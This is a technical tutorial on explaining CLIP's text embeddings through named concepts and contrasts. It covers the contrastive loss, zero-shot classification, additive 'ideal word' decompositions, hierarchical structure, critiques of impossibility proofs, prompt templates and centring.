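# Explaining CLIP's text embeddings with concepts and contrasts

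## What a CLIP text embedding is and what explaining it involves

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. The text encoder turns a word, phrase or caption into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers called a text embedding. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector of the same length, called an image embedding. OpenAI trained the two networks together so that the embeddings of a picture and its caption are close to each other. A program can therefore check whether a text fits a picture by comparing their embeddings.

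A person can't tell what a text embedding means by looking at it, because its numbers have no labels. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the embedding space as dense and not directly interpretable. Explaining a text embedding means restating it in terms a person understands, with some evidence that the restatement is right. The criteria for a good restatement depend on how the encoder produces the embedding and how other programs use it.

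### From a caption to a vector

The original CLIP's text encoder, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), works on lower-case text, so the caption "A photo of a striped cat" is first converted to lower case. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. One special token marks the start of the text and another, the end token, marks its end. In the default settings of Bumblebee, a software library that runs the model, the list has 49,408 entries and a text can fill at most 77 positions. If every word in the caption is a single token, the caption and the two special tokens take up eight positions and padding fills the other 69.

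The encoder looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each token and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The vectors then pass through twelve transformer layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other positions into each position's vector, and a small network then transforms the result. A mask limits the mixing to earlier positions, so the vector at "striped" can take in information from "photo" but not from "cat". The end token comes after every word, so its vector can draw on the whole caption. Radford and colleagues used the mask so that they could later start from a pre-trained language model, but they did not explore this option.

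The encoder reads out its answer at the end token. Write $h$ for the vector there after the last layer. The encoder standardises $h$ (an operation called layer normalisation, LN), multiplies it by a learned matrix $W$ that leads into the space shared with images, and divides by the length of the result:

$$t = \frac{W\,\mathrm{LN}(h)}{\lVert W\,\mathrm{LN}(h)\rVert}$$

The text embedding $t$ has 512 numbers in the smaller CLIP models of this design and 768 in the larger ones. As a vector, it always has length one, so its direction alone encodes everything it captures from the caption, such as cats, stripes and photographs.

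The original CLIP tokenizer fills empty positions by repeating the end token, while OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation, fills them with a neutral exclamation mark (*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, 2026). Under either convention, the embedding comes from the first end token, which padding cannot influence because of the mask. Code that mistakenly takes the vector at the last of the 77 positions gets a different one.

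### The contrastive loss

To compare two embeddings, CLIP uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For vectors of length one, the denominator is 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The squared distance between two such vectors is $2-2\cos(u,v)$, so a higher cosine means a smaller distance.

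Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained the two encoders to match images with their texts in batches of 32,768 pairs. They had first trained a model to predict the words of each caption, but it learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words occur but not their order. Replacing prediction with matching made the simpler model another four times more efficient.

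Take a batch of $B$ pairs with image embeddings $v_i$ and text embeddings $t_i$, and write $s_{ij}=\gamma\,v_i^\top t_j$ for the cosine between image $i$ and text $j$, multiplied by a scale factor $\gamma$. The loss that *Clipstral* (2026), the paper on a recent encoder from the company Mistral, takes over from CLIP then amounts to

$$L=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\frac{-\log p_i-\log q_i}{2},\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij})},\qquad q_i=\frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ji})}$$

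Here $p_i$ is the probability of picking the right text for image $i$ out of all the texts in the batch, and $q_i$ is the probability of picking the right image for text $i$ out of all the images. The loss is symmetric because it includes both directions. It falls when matching pairs have higher cosines than mismatched ones.

The factor $\gamma$ multiplies the cosines before they are compared. In CLIP it started at about 14 and was adjusted during training along with the rest of the model. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable. Suppose a batch holds only two pairs, with cosines of 0.30 for the matches and 0.20 for the mismatches. At a factor of 14, the probability of a correct match is about 80%, and training still changes the vectors noticeably. At 100, the probability is 99.995%, and training changes them almost not at all. A trained CLIP model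 can therefore distinguish matches from mismatches when their cosines differ by a few hundredths.

### Zero-shot classification

The trained encoders can do "zero-shot" classification, which means sorting pictures into categories without any labelled examples of those categories. The user writes a short text for each category, usually "A photo of a {label}.", and CLIP embeds it. CLIP then embeds the picture, takes its cosine with each text embedding, multiplies by the scale factor and turns the results into probabilities with a softmax, as in the loss. The original CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, compared with 11.5% for the earlier system that Radford and colleagues used as a baseline.

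Suppose a picture has a cosine of 0.28 with "A photo of a cat." and 0.22 with "A photo of a dog." Such low values are normal, partly because text and image embeddings occupy separate regions of the space (the modality gap). CLIP multiplies the cosines by a scale factor of 100, which gives 28 and 22. The odds are then $e^{28-22}=e^{6}\approx 403$ to 1, so "cat" gets about 99.8% and "dog" 0.2%. Without the scale factor, the split would be 51.5% to 48.5%. With it, even a gap of 0.01 between the cosines gives a split of 73% to 27%.

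For any two categories $A$ and $B$, the logarithm of the odds is

$$\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}=\gamma\,v^\top(t_A-t_B)$$

When CLIP compares two texts against an image, only the difference between the text embeddings affects the result, because whatever they have in common cancels out. Two text embeddings with a cosine of 0.99 still differ by a vector of length $\sqrt{2-1.98}\approx 0.14$. An image embedding that pointed exactly along that difference would produce odds of more than a million to one between the texts. Real images will rarely come near that extreme, but the calculation shows that two texts can have similar embeddings without being equivalent.

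Wording also affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by using the "photo" sentence instead of the bare label, and another 3.5 by averaging the text embeddings of 80 different sentences per category. A bare label can also be ambiguous. In a collection of pet photographs, "boxer" is a breed of dog, but nothing in the word alone distinguishes the dog from the athlete. The embedding of "boxer" therefore mixes the two senses, and an explanation of it has to account for both.

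### Successors and current uses

CLIP, released in 2021, has many descendants. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) lists about a dozen that keep the two encoders but change the data, the loss or the architecture. The best known is Google's SigLIP, which drops the competition within the batch and scores each combination of an image and a text separately. It uses a sigmoid, a function that turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1, to estimate whether the two belong together. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained the second version, described in *SigLIP 2*, on web images with texts in 109 languages. With image encoders of the same size and resolution, they report zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet of 68.3% for CLIP, 76.2% for SigLIP and 78.2% for SigLIP 2.

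| | CLIP (2021) | SigLIP 2 (2025) | Clipstral (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token vocabulary | about 49,000 | 256,000 | 131,000 |
| Longest text | 77 tokens | 64 tokens | no fixed limit |
| Read-out | end token | attention pooling over the text | end token |
| Loss | softmax over the batch | sigmoid for each pair | softmax over the batch |

Methods that need only the finished vector should carry over from one column to the next, but a method that depends on the end token will not work on SigLIP 2. Other current encoders include Meta's MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. Some newer systems, such as Qwen3-VL-Embedding, adapt a whole vision-language model to produce embeddings instead of using separate encoders. In *Clipstral*'s comparisons, these adapted models compete well at retrieval but trail the strongest two-encoder models at classifying images.

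The simplest use is search. The photo-library application Immich lets users find pictures by typing a description. They can choose between encoders, including SigLIP 2, but must reprocess the whole library after switching because vectors from different models are not comparable. People also compare vectors to classify images and to remove near-duplicates from large collections. *SAM 3* (2025) describes a model that outlines the objects named in a text prompt. Its text encoder has about 300 million parameters and comes from Perception Encoder.

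Image generators relied on CLIP's text encoder early on and have been moving away from it. The first versions of Stable Diffusion used it as their only text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium combines two CLIP text encoders with T5, a language model, according to *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026), while Qwen-Image takes its text vectors from a vision-language model. FLUX.2 has no CLIP encoder either. Its developer, Black Forest Labs (2025), coupled the image model with a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from Mistral.

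Generators also use different output from the encoder than search does. Most receive the vectors at all token positions, with or without the single vector for the whole text, and they may leave much of this information unused. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced each token's vector with an average over unrelated sentences that had the same word at the same position. The averages kept the word and its position but no information about the rest of the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 and two FLUX models still produced images that an automated judge rated about as highly as those from the full vectors, even for prompts that depend on which object has which colour. Knowing what a text embedding contains is therefore not enough to predict what a generator will draw.

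### Three meanings of "contrastive"

The literature uses the word "contrast" in three senses. In "contrastive training", it refers to the loss, which raises the similarity of matching pairs relative to that of mismatched ones. Tschannen and colleagues distinguish SigLIP's loss from CLIP's "contrastive loss", but *Clipstral* counts both as contrastive.

An analyst can also contrast two finished embeddings, for instance by subtracting the embedding of "a blue cube" from that of "a red cube". The analyst hopes the resulting difference vector represents the change from blue to red. This method needs no image or further training, and it would work just as well on embeddings from a model trained differently.

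The last meaning comes from the philosophy and psychology of explanation. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. In its example, Elizabeth opened a door because she was hot. This explains why she did not leave the door closed, but not why she did not turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would be a reason to do either. Similarly, fur might explain why CLIP labelled a picture "cat" rather than "lizard", but not why it chose "cat" rather than "dog". *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) adds that when an explanation names no foil, people supply their own and may choose the wrong one.

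*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure. The procedure removes named concepts from an image embedding and searches for a smallest set whose removal changes the classifier's answer. For ship pictures, one such set combines the presence of "bay" with the absence of "countryside". The foil is any other answer, so the question is less specific than "why a ship rather than a truck?".

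In zero-shot classification, the odds of CLIP choosing text $A$ over text $B$ for a picture depend on the two texts only through the difference vector $t_A-t_B$. A contrastive explanation of why CLIP chose $A$ over $B$ therefore describes how the picture's embedding lies along that vector.

### What an explanation can look like

The most readable form of explanation is a list of named concepts, such as "striped", "animal" and "indoors", with or without weights. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) presents a method that lists the ten concepts that contribute most to each prediction, and makes a similar list for each category. Such a list can contain only concepts that someone put into the vocabulary beforehand, and a plausible list is easy to believe even when it is wrong.

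A direction is harder to read but more precise. To get a concept's direction, Canizales and colleagues write several captions that mention the concept, average the captions' text embeddings and scale the average to length one. The cosine between this concept vector and another embedding measures how strongly the concept is present, and it can be negative. Researchers also use text vectors as concept directions to label components of the image encoder.

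A probe is a simple classifier trained on embeddings, with the encoder left unchanged, to test whether they contain a particular piece of information. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained probes to name the colour of one object from the embedding of a text such as "blue cylinder and red cube", and the probes were almost always right. But CLIP did little better than chance at choosing between a correct caption and one with the colours swapped, based on each caption's cosine with the image. A successful probe therefore shows that the embedding contains the information, but the cosine that decides CLIP's predictions may hardly depend on it.

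The remaining form is a sentence. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) start from a text embedding alone and use optimisation to search for a text that the encoder would map to it. They recovered more of the original words after retraining the encoder so that changing a single character barely moves the embedding. The embedding must contain some information about the words that are recovered, but it may also contain information about words that the search missed. The improvement after retraining suggests that the result depends a good deal on how easy the encoder is to search.

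## What contrastive training leads text embeddings to encode

CLIP's loss rewards only the matching of texts with images and contains no term for concepts, grammar or truth. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) relates it to mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(v,t)\ \ge\ \log B-L$$

Here $B$ is the batch size and $L$ is the loss. For CLIP's batch of 32,768 pairs, $\log B$ is about 10.4 nats, or 15 bits, enough to identify one image among 32,768. A lower loss guarantees that the text embeddings carry more information about images. But two captions that fit the same pictures equally well can share one embedding without raising the loss, however different the sentences are.

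The bound concerns only the amount of information, not how it is arranged in the embedding. Writing an embedding as a sum of concepts, or subtracting one embedding from another, assumes a particular arrangement.

### Ideal words

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, examined when the embedding of a phrase is a sum of parts. Take a grid of phrases, each combining a colour $i$ with an object $j$, and write $t_{ij}$ for their text embeddings. The grid is decomposable if

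$$t_{ij}=m+a_i+b_j$$

where $m$ is the average of all the embeddings, the colour vectors $a_i$ sum to zero and so do the object vectors $b_j$. Trager and colleagues call $a_i$ and $b_j$ "ideal words". An ideal word is not the embedding of the word itself. To get the one for "green", average the embeddings of all the phrases that contain "green" and subtract $m$. If the grid is not exactly decomposable, the same averages give the closest decomposable approximation in squared distance.

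A toy example with two coordinates shows the procedure. The four embeddings below average (2, 2.5), and the phrases with "green" average (3, 3). The ideal word for "green" is the difference, (1, 0.5). The ideal word for "house", calculated the same way, is (0, 1.5).

| Phrase | Embedding | Sum of average and ideal words | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| green house | (3, 5) | (3, 4.5) | (0, 0.5) |
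| green car | (3, 1) | (3, 1.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| red house | (1, 3) | (1, 3.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| red car | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |

The remainder is whatever the combination means beyond its parts. For example, "green house" can suggest a greenhouse. Averaging spreads this discrepancy over all four phrases, so "red car" can have a remainder even if nothing is odd about red cars.

Decomposability is a strong requirement. Five colours and four objects make twenty phrases, but if their embeddings decompose, they span at most eight dimensions, which is too few for twenty arbitrary vectors.

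In their main result, Trager and colleagues show when CLIP's embeddings meet the requirement. For a given picture, CLIP assigns each phrase in the grid a probability proportional to $\exp(\gamma\,v^\top t_{ij})$. If $t_{ij}$ is the sum of a colour vector and an object vector, this exponential is the product of one factor that depends only on the colour and one that depends only on the object, so colour and object are independent given the picture.

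The converse also holds. Independence means that, for any picture, the odds of "green" against "red" are the same whether the object is a house or a car. In terms of embeddings,

$$v^\top\big[(t_{\text{green house}}-t_{\text{red house}})-(t_{\text{green car}}-t_{\text{red car}})\big]=0$$

for every image embedding $v$. If the image embeddings span the whole space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so the two differences in the brackets must be equal. The embeddings therefore decompose exactly when the factors are conditionally independent under the model. In that case, and only then, the difference vector between "green" and "red" is the same for every object.

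Independence is plausible for a picture of one object, but it fails for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere. Suppose that "red cube" and "blue sphere" should each have a probability of one half, and "red sphere" and "blue cube" should have zero. If the colour is red, the object must then be the cube. Decomposable embeddings can't reproduce these probabilities, because the scores of the two correct phrases must add up to the same total as the scores of the two wrong ones. An additive explanation of a text embedding therefore leaves out attribute binding, so if the encoder does record which colour belongs to which object, that information is in the remainder.

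In experiments with a large CLIP model, the approximation worked well for classification. MIT-States is a collection of photographs, each labelled with an attribute and an object, with 28,175 possible pairs. When Trager and colleagues replaced the pairs' text embeddings with 360 ideal words, the share of photographs with both labels right rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On UT Zappos, a collection of shoe photographs, the share fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. Embeddings of the separate real words did worse than ideal words on both collections, at 10.0% and 8.4%.

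These figures don't show that the remainders are small. Trager and colleagues also proved that the replacement needs only a much weaker condition to leave the top answer for a picture unchanged, which is that the most likely value of each factor doesn't depend on the values of the others. Embeddings that are far from additive can meet this condition.

### Linear and orthogonal concepts

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove a theorem that derives additivity in a different way, in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They asked what structure image embeddings must have for a model to recognise familiar concepts in combinations that were absent from its training data. They assume $k$ yes-or-no concepts, one image embedding for each of the $2^k$ combinations, and a linear classifier for each concept. CLIP uses its text embeddings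 as linear classifiers of this kind.

They make three demands. The classifiers must leave room for every combination, and classifiers trained on a permitted subset must be right on all combinations. Classifiers trained on different permitted subsets must also give identical probabilities. The permitted subsets can be all those with just over half of the combinations, or all those with one combination and its $k$ neighbours, each of which differs from it in a single concept. If gradient descent on the logistic loss meets these demands, two things follow:

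- Each image embedding is a sum of one vector per concept.
- The shift that switches one concept on is at right angles to the shift for any other concept.

The proof relies on this kind of training converging towards the boundary with the widest margin. Because the probabilities must be identical, every training point must lie exactly on the margin. Switching "striped" on then always moves the embedding by the same vector and leaves the score for "indoors" unchanged. This vector must therefore be orthogonal to the classifier for "indoors". That classifier points along the shift for "indoors", so the two shifts are orthogonal.

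The theorem is about image embeddings and applies only indirectly to text. If CLIP's text encoder supplied ideal classifiers, the difference vector between "striped" and "plain" would point in the direction of the shift that stripes cause in image embeddings. But the theorem assumes that classifiers are retrained on top of a fixed encoder, whereas OpenAI trained CLIP once, on one dataset, with both encoders changing together. The theorem also requires identical probabilities across training sets, which no real system achieves.

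Uselis and colleagues measured how close existing image encoders, including those of CLIP and SigLIP, come to being additive. Sums of per-concept vectors accounted for 40–60% of the variance in the directions that the classifiers use, against 12–42% for a random baseline, depending on the dataset. The average cosine between shifts for different concepts was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Models with more additive embeddings also did better on unseen combinations. Additivity is therefore a fair first approximation for image embeddings, though it leaves roughly half of the variance unexplained. SpLiCE, which writes embeddings as weighted sums of named concepts, also depends on additivity and includes its own test of it.

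Their work also gives an upper limit on how many concepts can be freely combined. For linear classifiers to classify all combinations of $k$ concepts correctly, the embedding needs at least $k$ dimensions, regardless of how many values each concept has. A 512-dimensional embedding therefore allows at most 512 concepts to vary independently in this strict sense, far fewer than the properties people can name.

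### Hierarchy that comes from images

Concepts also form hierarchies: a labrador is a dog and a dog is an animal. The loss makes no mention of this, yet trained text embeddings reflect it. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, define a property called Hierarchical Angular Separation. Write $h_u$ for the embedding of concept $u$. The property holds if

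$$\cos(h_u,h_v)>\cos(h_u,h_w)$$

for every concept $u$ that has others below it, every $v$ below $u$, and every $w$ that is neither $u$ itself nor below or above it. So "dog" must be closer to "labrador" and "corgi" than to "cat" or "sparrow", while "animal" is exempt because it lies above "dog".

The violation percentage measures departures from the property. For "dog", it is the percentage of outside concepts that are at least as similar to "dog" as the least similar concept below it. If that concept is "corgi", with a cosine of 0.75, and 3 of 100 outside concepts reach 0.75, the violation percentage is 3%. Nguyen and colleagues ignored about 5% of the concepts below each node, the most distant ones, to reduce the effect of outliers.

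They took the concepts from ImageNet and the hierarchy from the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database of English. For text, they embedded the concept names. An untrained text encoder produced many violations at all levels of the hierarchy, and trained ones produced few. For images, they averaged the embeddings of the pictures that belong to each concept, and here much of the structure was present before any training:

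| Image representation | Mean violations | Same, with the hierarchy shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained image encoder | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| Trained CLIP | 3.0% | 32.9% |
| Random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |

Nguyen and colleagues computed the two sides of each comparison from separate halves of the pictures, because reusing pictures would have given misleading results. If the same labrador photographs enter both the "labrador" average and the "dog" average, the two are automatically similar, and even random vectors produce only 1.2% violations. The contrast between text and images also appeared in SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2.

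Their explanation for the text side is co-occurrence. A photograph of a labrador may have a caption that says "labrador", "dog" or "animal", but hardly one that says "cat". The word "dog" therefore occurs with pictures of all breeds, and the loss pulls its embedding towards their average. For a simplified loss with fixed image embeddings and freely adjustable text vectors, the best text vector for concept $k$ has, apart from sampling noise, the direction of

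$$\mu_k-\xi_k\,\mu$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average image embedding for concept $k$, $\mu$ is the average over all images, and $\xi_k$ is a number that depends on how often captions name the concept.

Suppose the average image embeddings are (4, 1) for labradors, (4, −1) for corgis, (−4, 1) for Siamese cats and (−4, −1) for tabbies, with equally many pictures of each. The overall average is zero. If captions with "dog" cover both dog breeds evenly, the text vector for "dog" points along (4, 0), so it reflects how the image embeddings are arranged. Its cosine is 0.97 with either breed of dog and −0.97 with either kind of cat.

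Nguyen and colleagues proved that under these assumptions, the violations at each concept on the text side can't exceed the violations and near-violations on the image side. They extended the result to CLIP's type of loss, if a strong penalty keeps the text vectors short. However, the guarantee is empty for real CLIP embeddings because the tolerance for near-violations exceeds 2, the largest possible difference between two cosines.

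The experiments are better evidence that the mechanism matters. Text vectors computed from CLIP's real image averages with the simplified loss had 9.6% violations. Shuffling the higher-level captions among the images, while keeping the number of each caption the same, raised violations to 54%. With both CLIP encoders trained from scratch on ImageNet, text violations were lowest when captions named either the specific class or a broader one, higher when they named only the specific class, and highest when the broader names were shuffled.

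If this account is right, the text embedding of "dog" reflects what pictures captioned "dog" tend to look like more than the word's dictionary definition. A concept that often appears with dogs in photographs, such as a lawn, can then be a legitimate part of the explanation.

Rare words are a problem under the same account. CLIP can place a rare word's text embedding near those of related words and still fail to match it to images. *LiteEmbed* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) gives the example of anarsa, an Indian sweet. The nearest neighbours of its text embedding were other Indian sweets, with cosine similarities of up to about 0.93, but CLIP recognised none of the test pictures of it.

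Agarwal and colleagues also studied hierarchy with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In their text embeddings of animals, vehicles and food, the first component separated a British Shorthair cat from an SUV much more than it separated two cat breeds. On the fourth component, the differences between breeds dominated. Similarly, in the toy example above, the coordinate that separates dogs from cats has a variance of 16, and the one that separates breeds has a variance of 1. The evidence from real embeddings is limited to one figure with a few categories, but it suggests that an analyst who keeps only the directions of highest variance may lose "Maine Coon" while retaining "cat".

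### Impossibility proofs and their assumptions

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that some kinds of meaning can't fit into an embedding space like CLIP's, however good the training. They assume perfect encoders that place every text and image at the best possible point on a sphere of unit vectors. Their simplified world has $M$ mutually exclusive object concepts, such as "chair" and "penguin", each with one representative picture and one name, and $M$ is no larger than the number of dimensions. They reason that if an ideal arrangement is impossible in this world, it is also impossible in the richer real one.

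An ideal space would have to meet four conditions:

1. **Categories.** A picture is closer to the names of the objects it shows than to other names. Pictures of the same object with different attributes are closer to each other than to pictures of another object.
2. **Attribute binding.** A picture with a certain attribute is closer to the attribute's name than one without it, and swapping the attributes of two objects changes the embedding.
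3. **Spatial relations.** Moving an object changes the embedding, and pictures that share a location or relation are closer than pictures that don't.
4. **Negation.** "Not chair" is further from "chair" than from any other text, and a picture of a chair fits "not chair" worse than it fits other texts. "Not chair" and "not penguin" are closer to each other than "chair" and "penguin" are, because many things are neither.

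Kang and colleagues aim to prove that the first condition rules out each of the other three. Their proof for negation is short. It treats a concept's picture and its name as the same vector, $x$.

1. No concept has a special position, so the concepts spread out evenly. The cosine between any two is then $-1/(M-1)$, and all $M$ vectors add up to zero. With five concepts, each pair has a cosine of −0.25.
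2. The vector $n$ for "not $x$" should be close to every other concept and far from $x$. Kang and colleagues therefore choose the unit vector with the largest value of $\sum_{y\neq x} n^\top y-n^\top x$.
3. Adding and subtracting $n^\top x$ turns this into $n^\top\big(\sum_{y} y-2x\big)$, where the sum now covers all the concepts. That sum is zero, which leaves $-2\,n^\top x$. The best choice is $n=-x$, so "not chair" points exactly opposite to "chair".
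4. Part of this works. The cosine between "not chair" and "penguin" is 0.25, while that between "chair" and "penguin" is −0.25, so a picture of a penguin fits "not chair" better than "chair".
5. But the two minus signs cancel when two negations meet. "Not chair" and "not penguin" have a cosine of −0.25, the same as "chair" and "penguin". The last part of the negation condition requires it to be higher, although three of the five objects satisfy both negations.

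The weak point is step 2. The opposite vector is the best one for that particular sum, but the negation condition consists only of inequalities, and other vectors satisfy them. Five evenly spread concepts occupy four dimensions, and the set-up allows for at least one more. Take a unit vector $e$ in the free direction and let every negation share it, so that "not $x$" becomes $(e-x)/\sqrt{2}$:

| Cosine between | Opposite vector | With the shared component |
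|---|---|---|
| "not chair" and "chair" | −1 | −0.71 |
| "not chair" and "penguin" | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| "not chair" and "not penguin" | −0.25 | 0.38 |

"Chair" and "penguin" still have a cosine of −0.25, so all the requirements for negation now hold. The proof therefore rules out one natural way of placing negations, but not every way. The shared component is in effect a direction for "not", which a real encoder could in principle learn.

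The argument about attribute binding has a similar gap. Kang and colleagues place a picture of two objects at the normalised sum of the two single-object vectors, again because that maximises a sum of cosines. They represent "red" as the same small shift for a cube as for a sphere, so "red cube and blue sphere" has the same sum as "blue cube and red sphere". But the binding condition requires only that the two embeddings differ, and moving them slightly in opposite directions would separate them without violating the other inequalities. Probes by Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh showed that real text embeddings do differ in this way. The proof is more useful for explaining why the cosine with an image depends so little on the difference.

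Kang and colleagues also tested spatial relations experimentally, by training a small network to score image-text pairs from CLIP's final embeddings. It got 25.4% right on a test where guessing gives 25%. A network given the cosine between every token and every image patch got 48.6%. The final embeddings may lack the spatial information, or about 20,000 training examples may be too few to learn to extract it. Because the first network used both embeddings, its result also doesn't show whether any missing information is missing from the text embedding, the image embedding or both.

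## Preparing the embeddings and choosing the concept vocabulary

Before explaining a text embedding with named concepts, an analyst has to decide how to word the texts, what to subtract from their embeddings and which concepts to allow. These decisions can change the explanation even though the encoder stays the same.

### Prompt templates

The simplest way to get a concept vector is to embed the bare word, but CLIP saw few single-word captions in training. Bare words can also be ambiguous. Radford and colleagues point out that ImageNet contains both construction cranes and cranes that fly. If both classes are named "crane", they get the same embedding and CLIP can't tell them apart.

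A template is a sentence with a slot for the word. The template "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet." makes it clear that "boxer" means the dog. Radford and colleagues also got better results by using "a satellite photo of a {label}." for satellite images, and by putting quotation marks around words or numbers that CLIP had to read in a picture. Using templates and averaging the embeddings they produce raised accuracy by almost five percentage points on average across 36 datasets.

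However, a template adds meaning of its own. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared bare names with names in a template on eleven datasets. The template raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 64.0%, but 4.9% of the pictures changed from correctly to incorrectly classified, so about 6.8% must have changed the other way. Accuracy fell on two datasets, from 46.4% to 42.4% on satellite images and from 45.8% to 44.3% on textures.

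Zhang and colleagues blame the similarity between a picture and the template with its slot left empty. When they grouped the satellite images by this similarity, it had a correlation of 0.9 with accuracy. A template that only added the same vector to every category's finished embedding would not change any prediction, because only the differences between text embeddings matter, so the template must affect some category names more than others. The correlation may also arise because pictures that resemble the template are easier to classify.

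In a related experiment, *DEFTS* (2026) compares three kinds of template. It projects image embeddings onto the subspace spanned by the category text embeddings, then assigns each image to the class with the nearest average. Better templates raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy but made little difference to the accuracy of this nearest-average method. The wording seems to affect where each text vector points more than which subspace the vectors span together.

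Averaging over several templates reduces the influence of any one wording. For $K$ templates with embeddings $t_1,\dots,t_K$, the concept vector is

$$c=\frac{\sum_k t_k}{\lVert \sum_k t_k\rVert}$$

Suppose each $t_k$ is the sum of a part shared by all the wordings and a part specific to its own wording. If the specific parts are equally long and unrelated, their average is $1/\sqrt{K}$ as long as each one, or a quarter as long with sixteen templates. Radford and colleagues averaged embeddings rather than probabilities, which leaves one vector per category, so classification takes no more compute than with a single template.

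The choice of templates still matters. *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge* (2025) combines seven general templates with one for the dataset. The general ones include "a photo of the large [CLASS].", its counterpart with "small", "a origami [CLASS]." and "a [CLASS] in a video game." This variety may help a classifier, but an explanation of "cat" shouldn't be based partly on origami cats. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) lists fifteen openings that are more neutral, such as "a photo of" and "a snapshot of". Some differ only in capitalisation, and the original CLIP converts its input to lower case, so it sees only ten distinct openings.

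An analyst can test a concept vector before relying on it. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) averaged the embeddings of several captions for each of 18 attributes, then checked whether labelled pictures had higher cosines with relevant attributes than with irrelevant ones. A picture of a truck should be closer to "wheels" than to "wings". Trucks had six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, which makes 72 comparisons. The expected order held for a consistently high share of the truck pictures, except in comparisons involving "text". These contrasts are easy, though, so a vector that passes could still confuse "wheels" with "headlights".

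### Centring

Averaging can't remove what all the templates have in common, and CLIP's text embeddings have a lot in common. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, embedded pictures and captions from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Two captions had a cosine of about 0.3 on average, and so did two pictures. For $N$ vectors of length one with mean $\mu$,

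$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} t_i^\top t_j=\lVert\mu\rVert^2$$

An average cosine of 0.3 therefore means that the embeddings share a component of length 0.55. If the embeddings were spread evenly around the sphere, the average cosine would be zero.

In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) studied embeddings before they are rescaled to length one. They found that captions form one thin, tilted ellipsoidal shell and pictures form another, and that neither is centred on the origin. For text, the distance from the origin to the shell's centre is 1.03 times the typical distance from that centre to a caption. By that measure, the shared component makes up about half of a caption embedding's average squared length. A few coordinates account for most of the shift.

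Centring removes the shared component. The analyst subtracts the mean and rescales the result to length one:

$$\tilde t=\frac{t-\mu}{\lVert t-\mu\rVert}$$

In the following example, the four embeddings have the mean (0.8, 0, 0).

| Text | Embedding | Mean subtracted | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| striped | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| plain | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | (0, −0.6, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
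| indoors | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0, 0, 0.6) | (0, 0, 1) |
| outdoors | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | (0, 0, −0.6) | (0, 0, −1) |

Before centring, the embeddings of "striped" and "indoors" have a cosine of 0.64, only because they share the first coordinate, which is the same for every text. Centring sets that coordinate to zero, so their cosine becomes 0. The cosine between "striped" and "plain" falls from 0.28 to −1.

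In practice, antonyms don't generally have opposite embeddings. For 71 pairs, Bhalla and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after. Antonyms evidently still have something in common after centring, perhaps their topic. A low cosine with "striped" is therefore not evidence for "plain", so a vocabulary needs both words.

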